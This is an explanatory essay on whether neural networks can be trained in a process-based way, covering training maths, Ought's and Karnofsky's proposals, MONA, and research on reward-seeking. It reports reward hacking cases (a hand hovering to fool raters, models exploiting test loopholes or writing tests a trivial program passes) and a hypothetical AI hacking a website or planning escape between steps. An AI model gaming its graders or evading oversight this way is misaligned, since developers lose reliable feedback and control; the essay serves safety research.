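# Whether neural networks can be process-based, and what interpretability can guarantee

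## Neural networks, training signals and the origin of the question

In process-based machine learning, people judge each part or step of an AI system on whether it is right in itself. In the more common outcome-based approach, developers measure the final result and keep whatever improves the measurement. AI safety researchers care about the difference because a system selected for good measurements may get them in ways nobody wanted. But nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and the standard way to train a neural network is almost purely outcome-based, so it is unclear how far the process-based approach can apply to them. Some researchers hope to recover part of its benefit after training through interpretability, which means working out what the parts of a trained network do. People disagree about how much safety this can provide.

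### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, uses one that reads handwritten digits and is small enough to describe completely. The input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, represented by 784 numbers that each give the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The output is ten numbers, one for each digit, and the largest marks the answer. The network has two "hidden" layers of 16 neurons each between the input and the output. Each neuron holds a number, called its activation.

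Each layer gets its activations from the layer before it. To find the activation of one neuron, the computer multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If all the weights leading into a layer go into one table (a matrix, W), the whole step fits on a line:

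a₁ = σ(W₁a₀ + b₁)

Here a₀ is the list of 784 brightnesses, b₁ is the list of 16 biases, σ is the squeezing function and a₁ is the list of activations in the first hidden layer. The next two steps work the same way, with their own matrices. Without σ, the three steps would reduce to one linear formula, which can express far fewer functions.

The network has 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights and 42 biases, for a total of 13,002 adjustable numbers, or parameters. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes a typical deep-learning system ("deep" because it has many layers) as having hundreds of millions of weights. The largest language models now have hundreds of billions or more.

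Thirteen thousand parameters are few enough that one can imagine setting them all by hand. In 3Blue1Brown's sketch of how this might work, neurons in the first hidden layer would respond to short edges at particular places in the picture. Neurons in the second would combine edges into loops and long lines, and the output layer would combine those into digits, so that a loop above a vertical line comes out as a 9. Every neuron in such a network would have a component role, meaning a job that people can state and check without mentioning the system's overall score. For example, someone could check whether a given neuron detects a horizontal edge near the top of the picture.

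### How training sets the numbers

In practice, people start with random weights and improve them through training instead of setting them by hand. This requires a measure of how wrong the network currently is, called the loss. Suppose the picture shows a 3 and the network outputs 0.6 for "3", 0.3 for "8" and 0 for everything else. A perfect output would be 1 for "3" and 0 for everything else. One simple loss adds up the squared differences: (0.6 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.25. Averaging this over thousands of pictures gives a single number, L, for the whole network.

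Gradient descent is the method for making L smaller. For every weight w, the computer works out how much L would rise or fall if w went up a tiny bit. This quantity is the gradient, ∂L/∂w. Then it moves each weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. LeCun and colleagues picture L as a hilly landscape with one dimension for each weight, and training as a walk downhill. The computer repeats the step until L stops falling by much. Adjusting all of a system's parameters together like this, to improve one measure of its final output, is end-to-end training.

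The loss L depends only on the network's ten outputs and is not defined in terms of edges or loops. 3Blue1Brown looked at the weights leading into the first hidden layer to see whether the trained digit network uses these features anyway, and found "not at all". The weights looked almost random, with some loose patterns, even though the network reads digits reasonably well. This is one small network, so the result may not generalise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes image models whose first layers might learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. In those models too, the edge detectors are a by-product of training, which gradient descent kept because they lowered the loss.

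The digit network is trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the system does something and receives a reward (a score for how good the result was) instead of the right answer, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

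A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of an enormous amount of existing writing, then refine it with further examples and reinforcement learning. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle: what looks dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and then rationalized that answer. A reasoning model compared pencils, coffee beans and candles in writing before choosing the coffee bean. Anyone can check that reasoning line by line, but the matrices that produced it are no more readable than before.

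### Reward hacking

A reward or a loss is only a stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking is earning high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who gets good marks on homework by copying someone else's answers. The marks were supposed to reflect learning, but the student got them without learning the material.

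Their cases from machine learning follow the same pattern. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which also raised the bottom face and was easier than picking the block up and placing it. Having people rate the result is the obvious fix, but it can also fail. In a 2017 experiment on learning from human preferences, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the raters.

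The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) traces the same failure in systems whose weights never change, where people only pick the best-scoring of several outputs or keep rewriting a prompt to raise a score. The problem has also persisted as models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that models found loopholes in developers' tests more often over the previous year.

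### Ought's essay of 2022

In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out an alternative in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was an applied machine-learning lab that was building Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that the essay contained "almost no new ideas", and mainly credited Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato for any it did contain. Both had already worked on the gaming problem. Christiano was the lead author of the 2017 experiment with the hovering hand, and Uesato had co-written the 2020 article with the Lego block.

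The essay places systems on a spectrum. At the outcome-based end, developers train the whole system end to end and supervise final results. At the process-based end, they break a task into steps that people understand and supervise the steps. (The phrase has since picked up other senses, and Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, points out that Holden Karnofsky's version rests on different ingredients from Ought's.)

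Ought argues that people routinely trust a process without seeing its results. Engineers and astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. A programmer expects an algorithm to work because she can reason about what each line does and how the lines fit together. Archaeologists who date the oldest stone tools can't check the answer against anything, so they reason from the age of the surrounding sediment, which they infer from the record of the earth's magnetic field in the sediment's minerals.

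These examples are good, but they also rely partly on results. NASA tested the telescope's parts on the ground before launch, and programmers run their code. People used reasoning to trust the whole, but they trusted the parts at least partly because they had seen them work. A process-based system can use results in the same way, as long as each result tests how well one part does its own job.

One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's two arguments for building AI this way is that data on outcomes is hard or impossible to get for many of the tasks where help would be most valuable, such as forecasting decades ahead, making policy or doing alignment research itself. Training a system on the 30-year consequences of its advice would mean waiting 30 years for each data point. Outcome data is plentiful for short tasks, such as keeping people watching videos, persuading them in a brief conversation or designing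 new toxic molecules. If AI improves mainly where feedback is fast, it will get good at those tasks well before it gets good at helping people think about the long term. Ought's solution is to break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, an approach known as factored cognition. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, for example, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, check each one for relevance and risk of bias, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People can already demonstrate or grade each of these steps.

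This argument holds even for readers who think AI takeover is unrealistic. Its weakness is that somebody has to know a good process. Stuhlmüller and Byun call their own iron-supplement procedure "far from a great process", and without outcome data it is also hard to learn whether a process was good.

The other argument is that a very capable system may game the score it is trained on. Designers cannot write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they use proxies, which don't fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. A weak system can do little except roughly what its designers meant. A very capable one has more options, and if tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions is an easier way to get a high score, training on that score will eventually favour it. If people instead understood the role of every component,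 and had built each one because they had an argument that it would fill that role, there would be no overall score for the system to game.

Ought calls this "safety by construction", which is a stronger claim than its argument supports. A few lines later, Ought writes that such a system "may be able to avoid this failure mode", and this weaker claim seems right. A person who grades individual steps is still giving grades, and training can exploit that person's blind spots much as it exploited the camera angle. Supervising steps does help, because each judgment the person could get wrong is smaller and easier to check.

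### The concession

Stuhlmüller and Byun raise one difficulty themselves, using the example of MuZero, a reinforcement-learning system that reached expert level at chess, Go and shogi. MuZero consists of three networks: one to represent the current position, one to predict how the position changes after a move, and one to predict the value of a position and the best next moves. These are the roles the designers intended, but they trained all three networks together, for reward and for consistency with each other. The second network, the "world model", therefore need not model the world in any way a person would recognise.

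They then apply the point to every neural network, writing that neural nets are "always in the outcomes-based regime to some extent" because "in each layer and at each node" a network relies on whichever "matrices that make the neural net as a whole work well". In the digit reader, these matrices are W₁, W₂ and W₃. Gradient descent set each of them according to its effect on L, and the best values for one layer depend on what the other layers do (a later section gives the calculation).

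This matters because process-based systems can't do without neural networks, or at least not competitively. Ought's process-based design for answering questions uses one network to turn a question into web searches, another to pull relevant passages out of the results and a third to summarise them. Developers train each separately on human demonstrations or feedback. People can inspect the plan that connects the three, but each is still a network whose weights came from gradient descent, so the design shrinks the outcome-based part without eliminating it. Stuhlmüller and Byun accept this, but they think that less of it is better even if some always remains, and that keeping the components small limits how much a network could compute without anyone understanding it.

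Developers also face steady pressure to make the black boxes bigger, because they can nearly always raise a given metric by training a system of distinct parts end to end. Doing so makes it less clear what each part means. In both computer vision and language processing, researchers started with structured systems, and end-to-end networks then performed far better.

This leaves two questions, the first of which is whether a deep network can be process-based at all. The concession is a reason to doubt it, but it concerns how a network's parts arose, which doesn't settle what they do. An edge detector that arose through gradient descent rather than design still detects edges, and a person can check that it does. Designers might also change how they build or train a network so that its parts have to fill prescribed roles.

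If people can inspect a network's structure, the next question is what that guarantees. A guarantee here means a proved statement that some property holds for every input in a stated domain, or for at least a stated share of them. Testing can supply the first kind only for tiny domains. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of different pictures the little digit reader could receive has 1,889 digits. But its weights are the same 13,002 numbers whichever picture comes in, which makes it tempting to look for the proof there.

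## Three meanings of "process-based"

Whether a neural network can be process-based depends on what the term means, and people use it in at least three ways. It can refer to how developers build a system, what they score during training, or when they score it. Ought's definition combines two of these, since it requires both understandable steps and supervision of those steps. But a developer can break a task into understandable parts without supervising any reasoning, or supervise the written reasoning of a single enormous network.

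### Structure

A system is process-based in the structural sense if it is made of parts that each have a role and does little of its computing where people can't follow it. Roles alone are not enough, because a system made of three huge networks called "researcher", "critic" and "editor" would still do nearly all its computing inside those networks. Ought therefore wants to limit the amount of both black-box computation and intermediate information that nobody can read.

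This sense comes in degrees, which Ought illustrates with a search engine. In the outcome-based version, developers turn every document and query into a list of numbers, then adjust those numbers and the network that matches them until users rate the results highly. In the process-based version, they first write down how a careful person would judge a search result, including questions such as whether the author is an expert in the field. They then train a separate network to answer each question. A compromise keeps these separate networks but uses user ratings to set the parameters of a tiny extra network that combines their answers. People can still check whether the network for author expertise identifies experts correctly, regardless of how users rated the results.

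A system can be process-based in the structural sense and still learn from results. Suppose a delivery company uses one module to predict travel times and another to pick routes, and every evening it corrects the predictor using that day's trips. The predictor has a role that people can check, and if both modules are simple enough to follow, the system is process-based in this sense. But nobody scores any reasoning, and all of the feedback comes from what happened after the predictions.

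### Step feedback

Jon Uesato, whom Ought credited for some of its ideas, applied the distinction in an experiment the same year. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) calls an approach process-based if it supervises each step of the reasoning, and outcome-based if it supervises only the final result. This definition concerns the training signal and places no limit on the size or opacity of the model being trained.

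The problems were grade-school arithmetic, and the steps were the lines of a written solution. Human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first line with a major mistake. A line had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Every line before the marked line counted as correct, and the marked line and everything after it counted as incorrect. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these labels.

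They also trained a second reward model, labeling every line by whether the final answer was correct. Both models score every line, but only the one trained on the annotators' labels received step feedback, because the annotators judged each line itself.

One of their examples shows the difference. A problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model that had learned only from final answers gave the correct answer, 12, but wrote in its reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day". Checking only the answer would miss this error, but an annotator reading each line would catch it.

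Machine-learning researchers now usually use "process-based" to mean step feedback, or process supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* likewise defines it as feedback on each step in a chain of thought. Uesato and colleagues add in a footnote that the steps need not be reasoning, because people can judge any sequence of actions either action by action or by its result.

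### No feedback from consequences

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, meant something different. His *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) proposed asking an AI in training for a plan to achieve some goal and judging whether the plan looks good to people, instead of asking the AI to achieve the goal. Byrnes worked out what this involved in a 7,000-word comment thread with Karnofsky, and the resulting reconstruction is more exact than the original.

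In that reconstruction, training has to meet two conditions. A reviewer judges a proposed action before anyone carries it out, and the judgment trains only the thinking the system has done since its previous action. If an AI proposes to send an email, the reviewer pauses the AI and rates the email, and the rating trains the thinking that led to it. Later events, such as the recipient's response, have no effect on training. Byrnes calls the restriction to the latest step "myopic training" and lists it among the main ingredients.

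The AI's thinking can be completely unreadable. Byrnes imagines an AI that brainstorms for five hours, with nobody able to see what happens, and then proposes an email. This still counts as process-based in this sense, provided the AI had no internet access or human contact during those hours, but it isn't process-based in the structural sense. Byrnes at first assumed that Karnofsky's proposal implicitly relied on limiting the black-box computation, then concluded that this was wrong for Karnofsky, though it might be right for Ought.

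The proviso about internet access matters because an AI that can act on the world within a step can still be trained on the consequences of its actions. In the thread, Byrnes describes an AI with free use of the internet that has to find a cheaper design for lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. It hacks a website, reads a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, and uses what it learned to propose an excellent first step. The reviewer sees only the proposal and rates it highly, which also rewards the hacking.

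Cutting the AI off from the world while it thinks, or "boxing" it, would prevent this. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky resisted describing his idea as boxing. He suggested a narrower fix, in which reviewers would ask the AI for alternative next steps to compare and forbid it to use browsers and other tools while it generated them. Byrnes's condition is stricter and makes for a clearer definition.

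This sense is easy to confuse with step feedback. Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, describes process-based training as human supervision and approval of "each local step", which could mean either. The two differ in which steps a score trains. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a late step also trains the earlier steps that made it possible, so developers can score every step and still teach a system to use its early steps to set up high scores later.

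*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this failure in a coding task. A language model earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests for a program, then another for writing a program that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that a trivial program could pass. The paper's alternative method, also called MONA, keeps both rewards but doesn't use the reward from a later step to train earlier ones.

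Rohin Shah, who worked on the paper, says that MONA is the same idea as in Byrnes's post. In the comments on his post about MONA with Farquhar and Lindner, he calls using process feedback and not passing rewards back in time "semi-orthogonal" choices. They are not fully independent, because a step score based on observed results brings those results back into training, even if the score applies only to that step.

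### Three distinctions that are not this one

Machine learning has several older distinctions that sound similar, and Uesato and colleagues separate theirs from three of them.

Supervised learning tends to be more process-based than reinforcement learning. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the most process-based method was purely supervised, with the model imitating human solutions line by line, and the most outcome-based was pure reinforcement learning on final answers. But reinforcement learning can also be process-based if it uses annotators' judgments of each line. And supervised learning can be outcome-based if a developer collects a model's own solutions, discards those with wrong answers, and trains the model to imitate the rest. The training code could be the same as for imitating human solutions, with only the choice of examples differing. Uesato and colleagues conclude that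 the category depends on the whole procedure that supplies the data, which often won't appear in the code. Someone who audits only the code could therefore easily misclassify the method.

Researchers often call supervision "strong" if it covers the intermediate steps and "weak" if it covers only the result. A chess coach who grades every move by who won the game gives strong supervision, but the grades contain no information about the moves beyond the result. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about people who evaluate reasoning. They may judge a step directly or by how it turned out, and the label doesn't show which they did.

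Process-based training is also different from reasoning in words. All of the models in Uesato and colleagues' experiments wrote out their reasoning, including those whose training checked only the answers. The written reasoning also need not match the network's computation. Uesato and colleagues expect most of the reasoning to happen in the activations, except in strictly modular systems, where the parts pass text to each other. Written reasoning still makes step feedback much more practical, because people can grade sentences but not lists of activations.

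### Hard cases

The table applies the three senses to cases that are easy to mislabel. WebGPT is an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web, and its row follows Ought's description.

| Case | Structure | Step feedback | No feedback from consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | No: three named parts, but joint training for reward | No: it plans in activations, so there are no written steps to score | No: the results of games train earlier moves |
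| WebGPT | Partly: searching, extracting and summarising are distinct, but the search strategy serves the final rating | No: for searches, the score comes from the final answer | No: ratings of answers train the searches that came before |
| Imitation of human text | No: one large network | Only if the text shows good steps | Yes: nothing the model writes has any effect during training |
| Imitation of the model's own solutions, filtered by whether the answer was right | No: one large network | No: nobody judges the steps | Depends on what counts as a step |
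| A reviewer who approves steps by guessing their results | Depends on the system under review | Yes, in form | Yes, unless the guesses come from observed results |

MuZero fails in every column, although a diagram of it looks more like a process than a diagram of an ordinary language model does. Ought places WebGPT between process-based and outcome-based systems. A person would recognise its stages, but it learns whatever search strategies lead to highly rated answers, which may not be the ones a careful researcher would use.

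Every large language model is trained mainly to imitate human text. In a sense, training on the next fragment of text scores every step, but the score measures likeness rather than correctness, and a model will imitate a confused forum post as readily as a proof. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process-based when the text consists of worked solutions that people wrote to show sound reasoning. Neither kind of imitation provides feedback from consequences, since the text existed before the model did. Some of that text survives because it succeeded, such as a business plan that raised money, but people brought about that success and the model could not have influenced it.

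If each line of a filtered solution is a step, the method fails the third test, because the check on the answer comes later and affects training on every line before it. If the whole solution is a single step, the method passes, because someone judges the solution before anyone uses it. Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that a step ends when the model gets a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account. By this rule, a solution that the model writes in one go is a single step. If the model stops halfway to run some code and read the output, the solution has at least two steps.

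Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explicitly allow the guessing reviewer's kind of approval, even though it looks outcome-based because she cares only about how things will turn out. Approval may rest on a prediction market, a large forecasting exercise or thousands of hours of research into what an action would lead to, but not on what happened when the system took the action. Karnofsky makes the same distinction, between training on the fact that X was achieved and training on the judgment that Y "seems like a well-reasoned step to achieve X".

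The definition is harder to apply when the reviewer is a machine. The reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers also makes predictions, scoring each line by the estimated chance that the solution will end in the right answer. But it learned to do this from the results of the model's own earlier attempts, so those results still reach the training signal, with a delay. Farquhar and colleagues exclude step rewards that developers derive from outcomes, which would seem to rule out this reward model's scores. Human reviewers also learn from experience, including experience with the system they review, so the distinction is less clear in practice. A reviewer who never learned how any approved step turned out would fully satisfy the definition, but would probably judge steps poorly.

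### The "shell game" objection

Byrnes's main complaint about the phrase applies to all of these cases. In his lidar example, the AI thinks for a while and prints that step 1 is to list the technical approaches and what their parts cost. It thinks again and prints that step 1.1 is to search every paper and patent on the subject, and so on. The printouts look like a process, but each one is the outcome of thinking that happens in a black box. Byrnes calls the label "almost a shell game" and says it mixes up what the developers plan to do during training with their hope that the printed steps are the only process going on, and that the AI isn't working out how to escape between them.

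One reply is that whether something counts as "process" or "outcome" depends on where people draw the boundary of a step. Byrnes himself gave three examples in the thread, from the largest step to the smallest. In the first, AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal on its own, works for three days while its owner checks only whether there is more money in the bank. In the second, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, runs through 96 layers of computation and outputs one fragment of text. In the third, a single one of those layers runs, and people inspect its activations. Each example has a hidden stretch of work followed by something to inspect, and the result of a smaller step is part of the process of a larger one.

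Byrnes was not satisfied, and asked how many steps there are in an hour of brainstorming on the couch that ends in a written plan. He suspected that "step" was being used to mean both any stretch of work that ends in something people can inspect and a stretch so short and simple that no dangerous planning fits inside it. Only the second meaning would be reassuring about what happens in the black box, and nobody had shown that the steps were that small. Karnofsky answered that he did not rely on their being that small. He agreed that the length of a step matters for safety but treated it as a separate issue.

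This is a good answer for Karnofsky's sense of "process-based". The boundary there isn't arbitrary, because it falls where the AI acts on the world. He claimed only that training would not reward dangerous behaviour for getting results, not that anyone could see the AI's thinking.

It is a weaker defence of step feedback. An annotator can confirm that a line is right, but not that sound reasoning produced it. In the structural sense the objection succeeds, because Ought wants less hidden computation. The only remedy is to make the hidden stretches smaller or learn to read them. In a neural network, making them smaller leads to a single layer, the smallest step on Byrnes's list. Karnofsky would instead call feedback at that level "internals-based supervision", and Byrnes notes that people can inspect a layer's activations only if they have good interpretability tools. They would also need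 the layer to have a distinct function they could check, which Ought's concession puts in doubt.

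## Whether every layer serves only the overall result

Ought's concession that neural nets are always partly outcome-based takes up one sentence. Spelled out, the argument behind it has four steps:

1. Gradient descent changes each weight only as far as this lowers the overall loss.
2. So training never selects a layer for a job of its own.
3. So nobody can trust a layer to have a component role.
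4. So the network is outcome-based.

The argument's premise is nearly true by definition, because the gradient of the overall loss determines the direction and size of every change to the weights. Its conclusions are less well supported. A network small enough to work out by hand shows what the argument gets right and why it doesn't apply to every network.

### Two weights

Take a network with two layers of one neuron each, and no biases or squeezing function. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and then multiplies the result by w₂, so its output is

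y = w₂ · w₁ · x

Suppose its job is to convert fathoms into feet. One fathom is 6 feet, so for x = 1 the target is 6, and ½(y − 6)² will do as the loss. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for each weight:

∂L/∂w₁ = (y − 6) · w₂ · x

∂L/∂w₂ = (y − 6) · w₁ · x

The gradient for w₁ contains w₂. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the output is 2 and the gradient for w₁ is (2 − 6) · 2 = −8. Gradient descent moves a weight against its gradient, so w₁ rises. If w₂ is −2 instead, the output is −2, the gradient for w₁ is (−2 − 6) · (−2) = +16, and w₁ falls. The first layer, the input and the target are the same in both cases, so the correction to w₁ reverses only because w₂, a weight in another layer, is different.

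An engineer would probably convert fathoms to yards and then yards to feet, setting w₁ to 2 and w₂ to 3. The number between the layers would then be a length in yards, which anyone could check with a yardstick without looking at the final answer. But the training loss doesn't favor these weights. It is zero for any pair whose product is 6, including 1 and 6, or −0.5 and −12, so w₁ has no correct value of its own. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent settles near 2.21 and 2.71 from the first starting point, and near −2.39 and −2.51 from the second. Both networks convert any number of fathoms correctly, but the number between their layers isn't in a unit that anyone uses, and in the second network it is a negative length.

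The two runs end with different weights only because they started with different weights. Ought's phrase "matrices that make the neural net as a whole work well" is therefore slightly too strong. Some of what the matrices contain is left over from the random start and remains because it didn't hurt performance.

End-to-end training can also destroy a role that a designer gave to a layer. Suppose the engineer sets w₁ to 2 and w₂ to 3, and later somebody wants the answer in hands, the unit for measuring horses. A fathom is 18 hands and a yard is 9, so she could leave the first layer alone and raise w₂ from 3 to 9. Gradient descent changes both layers instead. The gradient is (6 − 18) · 3 = −36 for w₁ and (6 − 18) · 2 = −24 for w₂, so the first layer changes more than the second, and after a single step the middle number is no longer in yards. Ought expects end-to-end training to erode meaning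 in this way.

Ought suggests a way to prevent it. One part of the system would propose changes, with reasons, and another would reject any change that left a component without a clear role, even if the change improved results. The two authors admit that this assumes a fairly clear distinction between components with and without such a role. A commenter on Ought's essay asked why the people maintaining the system would ever add that rule, given the pressure on them to optimise end to end. It's a good question, because the rule only matters when it blocks a change that would have improved results.

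### What the loss measures

In the fathom network, the loss measures the error in the final answer. But gradient descent works on any score that varies smoothly with the weights, including a reviewer's judgment of a single step. For example, a language model might write one line of a solution, which a reward model trained on annotators' judgments then scores. The gradient of this score runs back through every layer, and each layer's correction depends on all the others, just as w₁'s depends on w₂. Every layer still serves the overall result, which here is the approval of one line of reasoning. This training is process-based by the step-feedback definition.

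How training divides credit among the weights is therefore a separate matter from what earns credit. Ought's sentence is about the division, while the worry about gaming is mostly about what earns credit. Scoring sales figures reinforces whatever raises them, but scoring plans before anyone carries them out does not, however tangled the layers are. So the concession counts against only the structural sense of "process-based", not the other two. This matters because Ought cares a great deal about the structural sense, but "the network is outcome-based" is still too broad a conclusion.

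A developer can also change how credit is divided between the layers. In the fathom network, she could give the first layer its own loss, ½(w₁x − 2)², which for x = 1 has the gradient w₁ − 2. This gradient doesn't depend on the other layer, so w₁ will go to 2 wherever it starts. To write such a loss, she has to know what the middle number should be, as she does for unit conversion. For the digit reader, she would have to decide what each of the 32 hidden neurons should respond to and then label thousands of pictures accordingly. For a large language model, nobody knows what the layers' individual jobs should be.

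Dividing credit end to end isn't always best for performance either. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) argued that the method makes poor use of the modular design of neural networks, and showed simple experiments in which learning became inefficient or broke down completely. One possible reason is that a layer's updates depend on the layers above it, even while those are still poorly trained. In the fathom network's second run, for example, w₂ started with the wrong sign for the engineer's solution, and the first step took w₁ from 1 to −0.6, away from the 2 that she wanted. This is some evidence against Ought's remark that one could almost always do better through end-to-end training, but it is weak because developers have gone on to train far larger networks end to end with great success.

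### Roles that nobody assigned

The argument is also wrong to conclude that nobody can trust a layer to have a component role just because training never selects a layer for a job of its own. Natural selection favoured whole animals that left more offspring, and how well a heart pumped mattered only through its effect on that total. Yet in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published the theory of natural selection, William Harvey argued that the heart pumps blood around the body. He could state and test that role without knowing what selection had favoured.

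Some learning methods resemble natural selection even in their equations. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that certain reinforcement-learning updates take the form of the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection in which a type becomes more common in proportion to how far its success exceeds the average. In the learning version, the types are actions and success is their value. Because this match concerns only which actions become common, it does not imply that networks develop parts like organs. Gradient descent also adjusts all the weights at once, while mutations arrive a few at a time, which could make tangled solutions easier to reach in training than in evolution.

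Still, parts with roles could plausibly appear in a trained network when many later calculations need the same intermediate result, because it is more efficient to compute that result once in a form they can all use. Edges, for example, help with recognising every digit. The commenter on Ought's essay gave a similar example from robotics. A company could train one network to turn camera images directly into the movements of an arm. Or it could join a general vision network to a general action network, with a shared representation of objects in between, and spread the cost of training them over many products. The commenter argued that the second design would be cheaper. It would also give the vision network a more definite job, because the network would have to describe objects in a way that suits every product, and no single product's score would define its role. The fathom network has one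 input, one output and nothing to reuse, so it is an unusually hard place for a role to appear.

Training a network for an overall result can still produce parts with jobs of their own. Researchers have found edge detectors in image models, and they have reverse-engineered a small trained transformer (the type of network behind language models) that picks the largest number from a list. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarizes a recent audit of one large language model by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, in which about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main job.

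There is still reason to trust the parts of a trained network less than an engineer's components, because training does not guarantee that any given part will have a role. Someone has to look for one, and what they find may be incomplete. Harvey was right that the heart pumps blood, but physiologists discovered only around 1980 that it also releases a hormone that helps regulate blood pressure. Similarly, confirming that a neuron detects edges doesn't show that it does nothing else. An engineer's component needs checking too, but she knows what she meant it to do and can limit what it connects to.

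### Selection by reward and pursuit of reward

"Outcome-based" can also suggest that a network trained for high scores is trying to get high scores. Alex Turner disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The point is easiest to see in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, in which each update to the weights θ is

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, the gradient ∇ log π(a) is the change in the weights that would most increase that probability, and R is the reward. The reward multiplies the update, so a large R strengthens whatever computation led to the action. The formula doesn't require the network to receive the reward as an input or to represent it.

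Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example from Turner. A robot rewarded for picking up trash might develop a rule that triggers a particular grabbing motion when something it classifies as trash comes near the centre of its view. The robot would earn plenty of reward without having any concept of reward. Betley calls such a rule a "cognitive pattern", meaning a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, and says that patterns gain or lose influence through selection.

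This shows that pursuit of reward isn't automatic. But it doesn't show that it won't happen, since working out what the grader wants and then doing it is also a cognitive pattern, and it can earn a lot of reward. A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps to show when it would spread. It splits the change in the average of some trait z into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w · Δz]/w̄

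Here w is success, and the bars mark averages. The first term represents selection, through which the trait spreads if it is correlated with success. The second represents changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* treats the equation as bookkeeping rather than a law of how things evolve, which is enough here.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks, reasons about what the grader will check in 10 of them, and is then trained in a way that only makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward. If those 10 earn 0.9 on average and the other 90 earn 0.6, the overall average is 0.63, and the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader rises from 10% to 0.09/0.63, or about 14%. If both kinds earn 0.6, the covariance between this reasoning and reward is zero, and the share stays at 10%. So a grader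 that can be fooled favors reasoning about the grader, and making it impossible to fool may remove that advantage but still gives training no way to remove the habit.

The variety of the training tasks may also matter. A habit such as "make the tests pass" earns reward only in coding, while "find out what the grader wants" can earn it in coding, mathematics and customer service. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, explains the mechanism with a framework from the essay *Physics of RL*, in which a well-rewarded behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of rival motivations, and this effect carries over more to tasks that are more similar. In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. For each tenfold drop in its initial probability, the diversity needed for it to dominate is multiplied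 by about the same factor.

If real training works this way, it is awkward for developers, because widening the range of training tasks is also the standard remedy for a model that has learned something too narrow. But a toy model can't establish that real training does work this way. To settle such questions by measurement, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they test it on several models and reinforcement-learning setups. They argue that the debate over why traits spread has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, which researchers could compare and test using such measurements.

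### An experiment on what models pursue

It is hard to tell whether a real model pursues reward, because a model that cares about the grader and one that cares about the developers' wishes will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match. Turner's trash-grabbing robot would keep grabbing bottles even if it learned that its grader now preferred them to stay on the ground.

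The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, all written as if some claim about what the grader rewards were true. They did this rather than state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and do what it infers the testers want. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

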